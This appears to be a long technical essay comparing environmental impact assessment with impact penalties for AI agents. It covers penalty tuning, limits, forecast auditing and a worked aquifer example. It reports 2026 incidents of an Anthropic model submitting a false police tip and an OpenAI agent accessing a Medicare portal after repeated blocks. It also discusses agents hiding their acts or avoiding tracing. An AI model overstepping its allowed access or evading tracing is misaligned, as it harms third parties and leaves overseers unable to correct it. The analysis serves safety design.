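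Assessors can get around numerical thresholds meant to limit their judgment. Murray and colleagues (2018), in *The Insignificance of Thresholds in Environmental Impact Assessment*, reviewed ten recent assessments from British Columbia and found that assessors had used thresholds for fewer than 10 percent of the valued components. Whenever an effect exceeded its threshold, the assessors still called it not significant. They argued that the effect was limited in area or time, that the model was uncertain, or that the baseline already exceeded the threshold, and in some cases they substituted a less strict threshold. The baseline argument is especially bad for cumulative effects, because assessors can use it to excuse the next discharge into a river on the grounds that the river is already polluted.

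Ten assessments from one province are a small sample, and they may overlap with the ten from British Columbia that Singh and colleagues read. Hegmann (2019) critiqued the study in the same journal.

The low counts could also be good news. Singh and colleagues point out that the process may keep out harmful projects, so that only fairly benign ones reach the final judgment. For example, a developer who expects an assessment may move a road away from a marsh before anyone starts writing the assessment. When the researchers collected their data, officials had approved 78 percent of the projects, rejected 4 percent, and were still considering the rest. These figures fit both this explanation and the gloomier one.

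Early improvements probably account for some of the low counts, but it seems unlikely that they account for all of them. The 447 impacts were significant before mitigation, so those projects still had serious problems when assessors examined them. Assessors then stopped rating most of the impacts as significant because of measures that nobody had shown would work. Early improvements are an even weaker explanation for the British Columbia cases, where the effects exceeded the assessors' own thresholds.

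### Tuning the penalty strength

The person who sets β usually wants the agent to do its job, just as a developer wants its road. In their 2018 experiments, Krakovna and colleagues gave each grid world a second score, hidden from the agent, that measured what the designers really wanted, which was for the agent to do the task safely. They kept the β with the highest average hidden score over the last 100 episodes.

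This is a fair way to compare penalties, because it shows each one at its best, but designers could not use it directly in a real deployment. They use a penalty because they lack a complete score for what people want. If they had one, they could train the agent on it and drop the penalty. At most they could tune β in a test world where they know the right answer, and hope that the value carries over.

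In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues used only the task reward to choose β. They picked the highest value at which the agent still completed its task, which meant earning full reward for the exact agents and at least 90 percent of it for the approximate ones. If there is a careful way to do the task, this rule gives the agent the strongest incentive to use it that still lets the agent finish.

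But the rule also guarantees that the task goes ahead. Suppose a task is worth 10, and the only way to do it causes a deviation of 1. The agent will act at any β below 10, so the designers would pick 3 from the values in the 2020 paper (0.3, 1, 3, 10 and so on up to 1,000). If the only way to do the task causes a deviation of 20, the agent will act only when β is below 0.5, so they would pick 0.3, which is a tenth of the penalty strength for twenty times the deviation.

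An assessment process that never gives grounds for refusing a project has the same fault. This comparison is an inference. The problem did not arise in the 2020 grid worlds, because they all offered a careful route. Designers could guard against the problem by tuning β on tasks that include some the agent should refuse.

### Starting strict

Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high penalty strength, β, and lowering it until the agent becomes effective. This is safer than starting low because when β is too high, the agent does nothing, which usually causes little harm and is easy to notice. Designers who start low may not discover that β is too low until the agent has caused damage.

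Lindner and colleagues note that β, the weight on the impact penalty, generally has to convert impact into the units of the task reward, so a value that is strict in one setting may be lax in another. Turner and colleagues dealt with this by dividing the penalty by the total value of the auxiliary goals. In their grid worlds, reaching the goal ended the episode, and the agent could then pursue none of the auxiliary goals, so the penalty before multiplying by β was exactly 1. The task reward was also 1, so finishing was worth 1 − β, and agents never finished when β was above 1. The designers therefore knew which β to start from. In a real deployment, designers could start with a β at which the agent refuses even a job they know to be trivial.

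Lowering β step by step can still go wrong. The agent will prefer a harmful shortcut to a careful plan when

β < (extra task value of the shortcut) ÷ (extra impact of the shortcut)

The table shows three cases with invented numbers. In each, doing nothing has no value and no impact.

| Careful plan | Shortcut | Values of β at which the agent is careful |
|---|---|---|
| Value 8, impact 1 | Value 10, impact 10 | 0.22 to 8 |
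| Value 8, impact 1 | Value 10, impact 1.3 | 6.7 to 8 |
| Value 4, impact 1 | Value 10, impact 1.5 | None |

Suppose the designers start at 20 and halve β each time. In the first case, the agent stays idle at 20 and 10 and chooses the careful plan at 5. In the second, it is idle at 10 but takes the shortcut at 5. Lindner and colleagues warn about this kind of jump, and cite Armstrong and Levinstein's point that the useful range can be very small. If the designers cut β by 10% each time instead, they would reach 7.7 on the ninth cut and find the careful plan, but they cannot know in advance how small the steps need to be. In the third case, no step size helps, because the shortcut offers so much value for its extra impact that the agent goes straight from idleness to the shortcut.

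Starting strict should therefore work well against catastrophes, as long as the deviation measure scores them as far more impactful than any reasonable plan. It works poorly for separating plans with similar impacts. Designers should also run the trials in a simulation or a sealed test environment, because they learn that they have become too lenient by watching the agent do harm.

### A price or a limit

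At any fixed penalty strength, an agent will still choose a high-impact plan if the task's reward is large enough. Designers could instead set a hard limit on impact and let the agent choose the most valuable plan that stays below it. In the third case in the table, a limit of 1.2 makes the agent choose the careful plan, which no penalty strength would do.

When designers know what the task is worth, they can often get the same result with a penalty or a limit. Lindner and colleagues explain that β can represent the penalty rate implied by a limit, known as a Lagrange multiplier. Suppose an agent runs a factory beside a lake and earns 10x − x² by discharging x tonnes of waste. Discharging slightly more earns an extra 10 − 2x per tonne, which falls to 4 when x reaches 3. The agent therefore discharges 3 tonnes under either a penalty of 4 per tonne or a limit of 3 tonnes.

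Now suppose the fish die if the discharge exceeds 5 tonnes, and the designers have misjudged the factory's earnings.

| Actual earnings | Discharge with a price of 4 | Discharge with a limit of 3 | Discharge with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10x − x² (as expected) | 3 tonnes | 3 tonnes | 3 tonnes |
| 20x − x² | 8 tonnes, and the fish die | 3 tonnes | 3 tonnes |
| 5x − x² | 0.5 tonnes | 2.5 tonnes | 0.5 tonnes |

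If production is more valuable than expected, the price on discharge doesn't stop the agent from killing the fish. If production is less valuable than expected, the limit still lets the agent discharge 2.5 tonnes for a small gain, while the price prevents almost all discharge.

Designers could penalize dead fish instead of waste, so that the penalty jumps when waste reaches 5 tonnes. An agent with a perfect model would stop just short of the threshold, but one that estimates the threshold at 5.5 tonnes might exceed it. A limit of 3 tonnes leaves room for that error. Designers could also penalize the risk of crossing an uncertain threshold, as with the disk that fills up, but the agent will accept a high risk whenever the task reward is large enough.

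A limit on damage holds even when the task reward is badly wrong. If the agent can instead trade a penalty against task reward, that reward determines how much damage is worthwhile. This would be sensible if the designers trusted the reward, but according to Turner and colleagues, the penalty strength loosely reflects how far designers think they may have misspecified it.

Limits can also be set badly. *Environmental risk and market approval for human pharmaceuticals* considers a rule under which regulators would reject any drug whose environmental impact exceeds a threshold. A tight threshold could keep a revolutionary treatment from patients, while a loose one might not stop even very polluting drugs. *Analysis of the evidence to support the definition of specific protection goals* proposes collecting evidence on whether a threshold for organisms on land protects them, whether it is realistic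 in the field, and whether anyone can verify compliance. The same checks seem reasonable for an agent. For the factory, the need to verify compliance favors limiting tonnes of waste over limiting dead fish, because a meter on the pipe can measure the waste.

Using both a penalty and a limit gives the best result in every row of the table. The limit caps the damage and should cover all the agents that share the lake. The penalty discourages the agent from using up its allowance on jobs of little value.

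### Who does the measuring

A penalty or a limit can restrain a change only if someone measures it. A project developer's consultants usually predict the project's effects, and an agent's penalty is often calculated from the agent's own estimates. In the experiments by Turner and colleagues, the agent learned the value of each auxiliary goal by trial and error while it learned the task. In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues estimated reachability from the states and moves the agent had encountered, and treated any other state as unreachable. In 2020, they estimated the effects of doing nothing from the agent's experience. If the agent had never waited in a state, they assumed that nothing would change there.

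These approximations worked in tiny worlds that the agent could explore thoroughly. In a larger world, an agent could receive a lower penalty because it knew less. Suppose the agent has never learned that it can restore a company's records from a backup. If it deletes the backup, it loses no option it knew about, so a penalty based on its own estimates may be zero. This follows from the method, though the experiments did not test it.

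A consultant may bias a forecast in the hope of another contract. The grid-world agents had no such motive and made errors because they had not explored everything. But if an agent controls its own exploration, training could favor leaving it incomplete, because the agent isn't penalized for destroying options it never discovered.

Having someone else make the final decision does not seem to be enough. For major projects in India, a consultant writes the report and a government-appointed expert committee decides. Yet *An evaluation of air quality impact prediction performance* found that the evaluation of significance was the weakest stage of the reports it reviewed. A committee can insist on better work, but it still starts from the consultant's report.

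The table sets out remedies from the environmental studies beside possible equivalents for an agent, which are inferences.

| Problem | Environmental remedy | Possible equivalent for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors argue their way past thresholds | Make government thresholds legally enforceable (Murray and colleagues) | Enforce the limit in software that the agent cannot change |
| Assessors assume that mitigation works | Count only measures with demonstrated effectiveness in similar settings (Singh and colleagues) | Test the agent's repairs before reducing its penalty for them |
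| Affected people have no say | Give them more input into significance (Singh and colleagues) | Let them help set β and the limits |
| Regulators cannot check the work | Give them staff and technical capacity (Singh and colleagues) | Have a separate team measure the impact |

The separate team would probably help most. It could train its own model of the environment, freeze it before the task begins, and store it where the agent cannot alter it. That model would have gaps too, but the agent's choices would not have created them. A team that works for the company profiting from the task may feel the same pressure as a developer's consultants, so an outside body should do the measuring when the possible harm is serious.

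### When a safe penalty makes the agent useless

Critics of impact penalties often argue that no setting of β is both safe and useful. Useful work changes things, and a general measure of change doesn't separate the changes people want from the ones they fear. A β high enough to prevent a disaster might therefore prevent almost everything else.

Lindner and colleagues describe a case where this happens. An agent runs a chemical plant and earns reward for production, while the penalty depends on the mass of waste. Some of the possible reactions produce toxic waste, and others produce harmless waste such as oxygen. If the toxic reaction produces less waste by mass, the agent prefers it. Tuning β cannot make the agent choose the harmless reaction, because the plant shuts down at a high β and may release poison at a low one.

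The critics are right about this plant, but the problem is the deviation measure. If it counted toxicity instead of mass, the harmless reaction would incur no penalty, and the plant could run even at a high β. The critics could rightly reply that choosing such a measure requires knowing what people care about. This is one reason to combine arbitrary auxiliary goals with a list that people have chosen.

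There is also some evidence that an agent can be both safe and useful. With a penalty strength of 0.67, Turner and colleagues' full method got the best possible result in all five of their grid worlds. In four of them, the agent completed its task without the side effect. In the fifth, the best result was to leave the off switch alone and not finish the task. But each world tested for only one side effect, so we can't infer much from these results about an agent working in an office.

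Designers could also use the penalty only to prevent catastrophes. A fairly low β would then be enough, as in the first case in the table of careful plans and shortcuts. People could deal with smaller side effects in other ways. This approach works only if catastrophes have a much larger measured impact than ordinary work. A long horizon can narrow that difference, because almost every act changes the distant future.

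Lindner and colleagues suggest treating a high penalty as a sign that the designer should give feedback, so the agent doesn't always have to refuse. The agent at the chemical plant could stop and ask which waste products matter. If it asks too often, though, people may start approving every request without reading it. Designers could check for this by occasionally inserting a request that ought to be refused.

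## Checking predictions after the action

A person who approves an agent's request relies on a forecast of what the agent will change, and so does a designer who sets the agent's penalty. Environmental officials also rely on forecasts. For example, a highway agency predicts that a bypass will reduce the number of trout in a stream by a tenth, and officials approve the road. Someone then has to count the fish to learn whether the agency was right. Auditors have checked such predictions for several groups of projects, with mixed results.

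### How accurate the forecasts were

In the 1980s, auditors compared 239 forecasts from 29 US impact statements with what had happened. They found few forecasts that were plainly wrong, and even fewer effects that nobody had foreseen. But only 30 percent of the effects were close to their forecasts without qualification. Almost as many forecasts counted as accurate mainly because they were vague. For example, a forecast that a road may have some effect on fish is consistent with almost any later fish count.

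*Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects* (2000) covers 865 predictions from 28 UK projects. The auditors used site visits, interviews and documents to test 488 of them, and rated 79 percent of those accurate or nearly accurate and the rest inaccurate. They couldn't test the other 377, mainly because data were missing, the wording was vague or the prediction depended on time. They confirmed 44 percent of all 865 predictions and found 12 percent wrong, so the true accuracy could be anywhere from 44 to 88 percent. Delayed effects probably make up a large part of the untested predictions, because an auditor who visits five years after construction can't check a forecast for year twenty.

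R. C. Buckley's 1991 review of Australian statements gave a worse result. It covered 181 statements and found predictions less than 50 percent accurate, according to *Who's assessing the assessments*, an article in the trade magazine Canadian Consulting Engineer that takes the figures from Joanne Treweek's work on ecological assessment. The accuracy figure could mean that most predictions were wrong or that a typical prediction missed by more than half, so it isn't directly comparable with the UK figure. Bailey and Hobbs's *Environmental auditing* found encouraging accuracy for artificial waterways in Western Australia, but couldn't follow up many of the predictions because monitoring data were lacking.

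EIANZ's *Dealing with uncertainty in impact assessment*, an overview from a professional body in Australia and New Zealand, says that over-prediction and under-prediction are both common but that assessors rarely miss an impact altogether. The UK auditors similarly found only six unpredicted impacts. This is somewhat reassuring, though an auditor is unlikely to discover damage to something nobody measured. If a statement leaves out groundwater, as most in Ball's Canadian sample did, there may be no groundwater readings to audit.

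An agent whose forecasts are right on average can still underestimate the harm of the plan it chooses. Suppose it has ten plans that would each cause a deviation of 0.5, and its model independently estimates each one at either 0.3 or 0.7, with equal chances. The errors tend to cancel across the ten plans, but the agent picks the plan with the lowest estimated penalty. At least one plan has an estimate of 0.3 in 99.9 percent of cases, so the agent almost always underestimates the harm of the plan it carries out. A developer who compares ten routes for a road has the same problem, though officials may ask why the chosen route looks so much better than the rest.

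The newest of these audits is from 2000, so their percentages are a poor guide to the accuracy of today's environmental models. The untestable predictions are more relevant now, because better models do not fix vague wording or missing records.

### Making a forecast testable

*Environmental impact assessment* (short title, 1991), an article on prediction and monitoring, recommends stating predictions as clearly as possible so that people can evaluate them and design monitoring around them. For the bypass, a testable forecast might be that within three years of the road's opening, the number of trout in the two kilometers below the bridge will be 10 to 20 percent lower than it would have been without the road.

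The last part is the hardest to check, because nobody can observe the stream without the road. Suppose the stream had 300 trout before the road opened and 200 three years later, while a similar stream in the next valley, with no new road, went from 300 to 240. If both streams would otherwise have changed in the same way, the road accounts for 40 of the 100 lost trout, or 13 percent of the original number, and the forecast was right. An auditor who looked only at the first stream would have measured a 33 percent loss and called the forecast badly wrong. The 1991 article gives a similar example, comparing organisms at existing marinas with those at natural sites in an area where a developer proposes a new marina.

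An agent's rollout produces numbers, so vagueness is less of a problem. But the rollout from the baseline describes a world that never happens, so designers need their own version of the second stream. If an agent plans to change a setting on many similar servers, they can have it change a random half and leave the rest alone for a while. They also have to save the forecast before the agent acts. Otherwise they may have only a later version of the model to compare with the outcome, and that version may already have been updated using that outcome.

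Agents have an advantage here because they can make many predictions in a short time. The UK auditors needed 28 projects to collect 865 predictions. An agent that runs 24 jobs a day and makes one forecast for each would produce about that many in 36 days. That is enough to find common errors quickly, but it does not help with rare accidents or with effects that take years.

### Monitoring that can still change something

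A highway agency might check its predictions by counting trout, and check its mitigation by comparing the water entering a settling pond with the water leaving it. Storey's *Towards increasing the utility of follow-up in Canadian EA* describes both checks as part of designing follow-up under Canada's 1992 assessment law.

Adaptive management goes a step further, because managers agree in advance to change how they run the project if the readings are bad. They need to choose what to measure, what reading triggers action, and what action to take. The trigger has to come well before the damage. Suppose trout need 6 milligrams of oxygen per liter, the level is falling by 0.2 a month, and it takes four months to get a reading, confirm it and install an aerator. Then

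trigger level = limit + (monthly decline × months to respond) = 6 + (0.2 × 4) = 6.8

If the response took 20 months, the trigger would have to be 10. A river that starts at 9 would be past that trigger before the project began, so monitoring could not save the trout. The agency would have to install the aerator before building anything.

Managers must also still be able to carry out the remedy. After a bypass opens, the agency can use less salt or enlarge a pond, but it is very unlikely to move the road. Alabama Power can aerate the Coosa because it still operates the dams. If acid starts to drain from a mine ten years after the company has left, the people who see the monitoring data may have neither the money nor the duty to respond.

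EIANZ notes that adaptive management requires strong management frameworks, well-targeted monitoring and effective responses. The audits suggest that monitoring is often missing. According to Canadian Consulting Engineer, Treweek concluded that the lack of it "effectively renders ecological impact assessment useless" as a means of regulation. That seems too strong, since an assessment can improve a road's route before construction. But without monitoring, the next assessor can't learn from its mistakes. The UK auditors also called for more enthusiasm for checking predictions afterwards.

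Good figures are hard to find on how often a bad monitoring result leads anyone to change a project. Singh and colleagues' review of 68 statements gives some reason to doubt that it happens often. If a developer has promised mitigation only "where feasible," a bad result doesn't clearly oblige it to do anything.

### How errors grow in a rollout

An inaction rollout is a long forecast. Krakovna and colleagues' agents had a perfect model of inaction in 2018 and could learn one in tiny worlds in 2020, but a simulator of an office or a river would make errors at every step.

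If a simulator has a 1 percent chance of an error at each step, and the errors are independent, the chance that n steps contain no error is 0.99ⁿ. That is 90 percent for 10 steps, 37 percent for 100, and about 0.004 percent for 1,000. To have a 90 percent chance of getting 1,000 steps right, the simulator would need an error rate of about one in 10,000 steps.

A penalty doesn't need a perfect simulation, but it matters whether the simulation's errors die out or grow. Suppose a simulator adds an error of 1 gigabyte to its forecast of disk use at each step, always in the same direction. Suppose also that, at each step, a fixed share of the accumulated error either disappears or is added again.

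| What happens to existing errors at each step | Error after 20 steps | Error after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| They shrink by 5% | 13 GB | 20 GB |
| They stay the same | 20 GB | 100 GB |
| They grow by 5% | 33 GB | 2,610 GB |

Errors shrink when something pulls the system back to normal, as a cleanup program does when it deletes more files from a fuller disk. They grow when one mistake leads to others. The three simulators look fairly similar after 20 steps, the length of the vase episodes, but one of them is useless after 100. A short test therefore can't show whether a simulator will work over a long rollout.

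Some errors cancel because the penalty depends on the difference between two rollouts. If the simulator overestimates next month's traffic by the same amount in both, the difference can still be right. Errors are less likely to cancel when the agent has done something new. The rollout from the baseline then covers familiar conditions, while the other covers conditions the simulator has rarely or never encountered, so the errors are larger in the rollout that should show the agent's effect.

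Assuming that nothing changes in a state where the agent has never waited, as the 2020 method did, makes this worse for delayed effects. A vase on a moving belt would stay on the belt and never break. In a larger world, the assumption would hide the kind of harm that rollouts are supposed to catch. (This follows from the method, and the experiments did not test it.)

Discounting does not solve this problem, even though a discount factor of 0.99 also leaves 37 percent of the weight on step 100. It treats an unreliable forecast of harm as a forecast of less harm. If a simulator predicts whether an archive will survive no better than a coin toss, the expected loss is half the archive, however far away the loss is. Designers should let the uncertainty increase with distance in time and still penalize it.

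They can also test long forecasts without waiting years, by starting the simulator from last year's records, running it forward to today, and comparing the result with what happened. This covers the full horizon, but only for the kinds of action that people or agents took last year. Beyond the longest horizon at which the simulator has passed such a test, it seems safer to treat the outcome as unknown than to trust its forecast.

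### Eighty days to notice

Even a good plan for checking forecasts depends on somebody noticing what the agent did. The timelines of two incidents from 2026 show how slow detection can be at companies with large monitoring budgets, although neither incident was a test of impact penalties.

On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had told it to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that the instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive. They did not rule out submitting forms, and the model did harm by submitting one.

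A month earlier, an AI agent from OpenAI had gained unauthorized access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It was researching public spending on medicine and had been blocked repeatedly, according to the Australian Prime Minister's *Press conference* (2026). Officials did not believe at that stage that it had accessed any personal information. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the dates from documents tabled in parliament.

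| | False police tip | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acts | 18 July | 19 June (Australian time) |
| The company identifies the incident | 28 September, after 72 days | By 12 August, within 54 days |
| The company notifies the agency affected | 7 October, 9 days later | 10 September, 29 days later |
| Total | 81 days | 83 days |

Neither agency noticed its incident on its own. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the Philadelphia police found the tip in their website's records after Anthropic told them about it. The tip had gone to spam and never reached an investigator. OpenAI emailed its warning to a mailbox for public tip-offs, where Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, first saw it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. About a third of the Medicare delay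 came after OpenAI had documented the incident, so better detection alone would not have eliminated the delay.

In both cases the agent's effect was immediate. The tip was in the police records from the night Claude sent it. If an effect takes a year to appear, the time needed to notice it is added to that year. The companies also eventually found both of these incidents, and nobody can calculate the delay for those they have missed.

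The harm in both cases was small. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which covers the tip and several other kinds of behavior, describes the real-world impact as minimal. The delay would matter more if an agent repeated the act. If it sent one false tip a night, it would have sent more than seventy before anyone at the company noticed.

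A search of old records can miss incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 transcripts, or records of a model's actions, for unauthorized access to real systems. The scan found three cases but missed a set of transcripts. In August, while preparing material for an outside evaluator, the company identified that set and found a fourth incident in it, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, using an automatic first stage to pick out 9.2 million for Claude to review. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

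Anthropic published that result on 9 September and discovered the police tip 19 days later. The two findings are consistent, because the company rates the tip and similar behavior as much less severe. But a search for severe incidents will miss small ones, and cumulative effects are made up of small ones. Designers who want to catch those need a second kind of search that counts minor events and checks whether the total is rising.

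### Acting in stages

If detection is slow, an agent can limit the damage by acting on a small scale first. Suppose it wants to change a setting on 1,000 servers, and the change contains a fault that makes a server fail ten days later. The agent changes 10 servers, then 100, then the remaining 890, waiting between stages. Staff stop the process when the first server fails.

| Wait between stages | Servers changed before the first failure |
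|---|---|
| No wait | 1,000 |
| 3 days | 1,000 |
| 7 days | 110 |
| 14 days | 10 |

Stages protect the servers only if the wait is long enough for the fault to appear and for somebody to notice it. With an 80-day detection delay, the agent would need almost six months to finish safely. Faster monitoring makes the agent safer, and also more useful because the agent can move on sooner.

Some harm appears only at full scale. The new setting might work on 110 servers but overload the network when all 1,000 use it. Adding servers gradually near the end would help, as would keeping the old setting ready to restore. Other actions can't be tested on a small scale. An agency can test one settling pond before building twenty of the same design, but it can't build a tenth of a dam to see how it affects the mussels. People have to rely on forecasts for such actions, and for any the agent can't reverse,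 so those forecasts deserve the most checking beforehand.

### Logs that outlast the effect

When a server fails ten days after a change, staff need to work out which of many changes caused it. A useful log would record each action, the time, the version of the agent, what it touched, which other programs it instructed, and what the simulator predicted. The recorded prediction lets staff tell whether the agent acted despite a predicted failure or the simulator failed to predict it. A higher penalty strength might prevent the first kind of failure, but the second requires a better simulator.

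Designers have to keep logs for longer than the slowest effect they care about takes to appear, plus the time it takes to discover that effect. A company that deleted its logs after 60 days could not have traced a false tip that it discovered on day 72. Tracing the January incident that Anthropic found in August would have required keeping logs for about seven months. Designers also have to protect the logs from the agent, because an agent that loses reward whenever somebody traces harm to it has a reason to make tracing difficult.

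A log shows what came before a failure but does not prove what caused it. If 30 agents and 200 employees use the same system, any of thousands of actions may have caused the failure. The comparison with unchanged servers helps here too. If 8 percent of the changed servers failed and 1 percent of the others did, the change probably caused about seven failures per hundred changed servers, though nobody can tell which failures those were.

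The people affected could do more of the tracing if they knew that an agent had acted. The police had the tip in their records all along, but apparently had no indication that it came from an AI model. A label on everything an agent submits, with an address for complaints, would have shown them where to send questions. This is an inference from the incident, and a label would help only if people looked at the submission.

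### Charging for harm when it appears

Since forecasts are unreliable, it is tempting to penalize an agent for the harm that occurs and ignore the forecast. The initial inaction baseline already works this way within an episode. Designers could also combine the two. Write d̂ for the predicted deviation and d for the one they eventually observe. The agent pays

β · d̂ when it acts, and β · (d − d̂) when the effect appears

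The initial penalty and the later correction add up to β · d, so the total matches the true effect even if the forecast was wrong. With β at 20, a forecast of 0.2 and an actual deviation of 1, the agent loses 4 at the start and 16 later. If no harm occurs, it gets the 4 back. Some governments use a similar arrangement for mines. The company deposits money before it digs and gets it back after restoring the site.

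A late penalty may not influence the agent, though. A penalty changes behavior because a training program adjusts the agent in response to it. Suppose the harm appears 5,000 steps after the act, while training is still running. If the designers subtract the penalty at step 5,000, discounting reduces it to almost nothing as measured at the time of the act, and training may associate it with whatever the agent is doing then. The designers can avoid both problems by using the log to find the original act and subtracting the penalty there, as long as they have stored enough of that episode to train on it again.

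A penalty recorded after training ends doesn't change the behavior of a deployed agent with fixed settings. The agent can learn during training to expect late penalties, but only if they are common enough there. Suppose deleting an archive is worth 10 to the agent and the late penalty is 20. If people trace the loss back to the agent 70 percent of the time, and training is still running in 60 percent of those cases, the expected penalty is 20 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 8.4. This is less than 10, so the agent deletes the archive.

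Raising the late penalty to about 48 would restore the expected value of 20. But the agent would then receive large, rare penalties, which are hard to learn from. After a single mistake in tracing, it would be penalized heavily for something it did not do. It would also gain more by hiding its acts, or by delaying the harm until training had ended.

It seems better to use late effects mainly to correct the forecaster. If a simulator predicted 100 broken records over the past year and people found 150, the designers can raise its future estimates by half until they have fixed the cause. The next agent then receives a more accurate penalty when it acts, even if the agent that broke the records no longer exists. This works best when a separate team controls the simulator, so that an agent can't influence the corrections. The first harm of each kind still goes unpenalized, and the team can correct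 only for effects that somebody has found.

The company that runs the agent usually outlasts any one training run, so a penalty imposed late can still change the company's behavior. Fortune reports that after the police tip, Anthropic said it was modifying its training to make further misbehavior less likely. A fine or a duty to repair the damage would give a company a reason to look for late effects in its forecasts before anyone else observes them. It would also give the company a reason to avoid examining its own logs closely, unless outsiders can inspect them or the penalty is much lower for harm that the company reports itself.

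## A worked example: pumping water near a wetland

The choices covered so far interact, so even if a designer gets most of them right, the penalty can still fail to protect what it was meant to. This example uses an invented aquifer, which is simple enough to show the problem with exact numbers.

Hydrologists use imaginary aquifers for a similar reason. The Groundwater Project's *6.1 Case Study 1*, a chapter in an online textbook, simulates one well in a made-up desert basin and adds one complication at a time. In the simplest version, 200 years of pumping reduce the river's flow by 1,898 cubic meters a day. Once the model includes rainfall and plants that draw on groundwater, the same well reduces it by only 652.

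### One agent

An aquifer holds 100 units of water, and nothing refills it. An agent earns a reward of 1 for each unit it pumps, and it can pump one unit per step for 30 steps before its job ends. If storage falls below 80 units, a nearby wetland dies 10 steps later and never recovers.

The deviation, d, is 1 if the wetland is dead in the actual world but alive in the comparison world, and 0 otherwise. The amount of water left does not affect d. The table uses the stepwise inaction baseline, which leaves out only the agent's latest act.

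| Step | Total pumped | Water left | Wetland | Penalty without rollouts | Penalty with 10-step rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 99 | Alive | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 20 | 80 | Alive | 0 | 0 |
| 21 | 21 | 79 | Alive, but certain to die | 0 | β |
| 22 | 22 | 78 | Alive, but certain to die | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | 30 | 70 | Alive, but certain to die | 0 | 0 |
| 31 | 30 | 70 | Dead | 0 | 0 |

The 21st unit pushes the total past what the wetland can survive. Without rollouts, the agent is never penalized for it, because at step 21 the wetland is alive with or without that unit, and at step 31 it is dead whatever the agent does in that step. Pumping has ended by then, and anyone who inspected the wetland on the last day of pumping would have found it alive.

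With a rollout that runs 10 steps past the act, the wetland dies in one simulation and survives in the other, so the agent is penalized β at step 21. It receives no penalty for the 22nd to 30th units, because by then the wetland would die anyway. A nine-step rollout, like the one Turner and colleagues used, ends at step 30, one step too early to include the wetland's death.

An agent that stops at 20 units earns 20, and one that carries on earns 30 − β. Pumping on is therefore worth 10, and β has to exceed 10 to prevent it. If designers use the discounted sum that Krakovna and colleagues proposed, a permanent loss k steps away counts for only γᵏ, so the condition becomes

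β > 10 ÷ γᵏ

With γ at 0.95 and a lag of 10 steps, γᵏ is about 0.60 and β has to exceed about 16.7. If the wetland takes 100 steps to die, γᵏ is about 0.006 and β has to exceed about 1,690. (These figures assume that the agent values later units as much as the current one. If it also discounts its earnings at 0.95, they fall to about 13.4 and 1,355.)

| Penalty | What the agent pays for pumping all 30 units | β needed to save the wetland |
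|---|---|---|
| Stepwise, no rollout | 0 | No value works |
| Stepwise, rollout shorter than 10 steps | 0 | No value works |
| Stepwise, rollout of 10 steps or more, compared at its end | β | Above 10 |
| Stepwise, discounted rollout, lag of 10 steps | 0.60β | Above 16.7 |
| Stepwise, discounted rollout, lag of 100 steps | 0.006β | Above 1,690 |
| Stepwise, long rollout in which the agent finishes its plan, compared at its end | 0 | No value works |
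| Initial inaction, no rollout, episode ends at step 30 | 0 | No value works |

In the sixth row, the rollout follows the agent's own policy, as Lindner and colleagues suggest. The penalty disappears for the same reason as in the example of the disk that fills up. If the agent skips any one unit, the other 29 still kill the wetland.

A β of 1,690 would save the wetland in the slow case, but it would also apply to everything else the agent does. Suppose the agent has to trample a few reeds to reach the pump, and designers extend d to count that as an immediate deviation of 0.02. The penalty for the reeds would be about 34, which is more than the agent could earn from all 30 units, so it would leave the water in the ground. Designers who face long lags should fix the discounting instead of raising β to make up for it.

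Lags can differ this much within a single valley. *Streamflow Depletion by Wells* (Barlow and Leake, 2012) compares two hypothetical wells in a model of a real basin in southern Arizona, about 1.5 and 6 miles from the San Pedro River. A well at first takes water stored in the aquifer, and only later water that would have been in the river. The nearer well takes about 5 years to draw mostly on the river, and the farther one takes nearly 90. With one-year steps and γ at 0.95, an effect 5 years away keeps 77 percent of its weight and one 90 years away keeps 1 percent. An agent choosing where to drill would therefore have a strong reason to prefer the farther well, even if both wells eventually took the same amount from the river.

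### Charging for water or limiting it

Designers could penalize the pumping of water itself, so that they don't have to forecast the wetland's death. With a constant penalty of 0.90 per unit, the agent gains a net 0.10 per unit and pumps all 30 units. With a penalty of 1.10, it loses 0.10 per unit and pumps none. With a penalty of exactly 1, it has no reason to prefer any amount. A limit of 20 units gives people what they want, which is 20 units of water and a living wetland.

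The difficulty is more general than this example. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, prove that a fixed penalty can miss the desired solution at every setting. In their example, a program chooses an angle x between 0 and 90 degrees to make cos x as small as possible, while sin x has to stay at or below a limit. If the limit is 0.5, the right answer is 30 degrees. With a fixed penalty the program minimizes

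cos x + c · sin x

If c is below 1, the program chooses 90 degrees and breaks the limit. If c is above 1, it chooses 0 degrees and gives up more than it needs to. At c = 1, those two extremes score equally, and 30 degrees still scores worse than either.

A penalty that rises as the aquifer empties would work better than a constant one. If the penalty for the nth unit is 0.048n, it is 0.96 for the 20th unit and about 1.01 for the 21st, so the agent stops at 20. But the designers have to know both the threshold and the value of the water to set that penalty, while the limit depends only on the threshold. If each unit turns out to be worth 2, the agent pumps all 30, because the penalty for the last one is only 1.44.

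Ramirez and colleagues also argue that a stated limit is easier to hold people to. Anyone can check whether the agent pumped more than 20 units, and raising the limit to 25 is a visible decision to accept more risk. In this example, lowering the penalty from 1.10 to 0.90 would kill the wetland, but it could look like routine tuning. They don't object to penalties for softer preferences, where nobody has a particular level in mind.

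### Two agents

Now suppose two agents share the aquifer and plan to pump at the same time, each taking 15 units at one per step. Together they would take the same 30 units as before. Storage would reach 80 after step 10 and 78 after step 11, and the wetland would die at step 21, six steps after both had finished.

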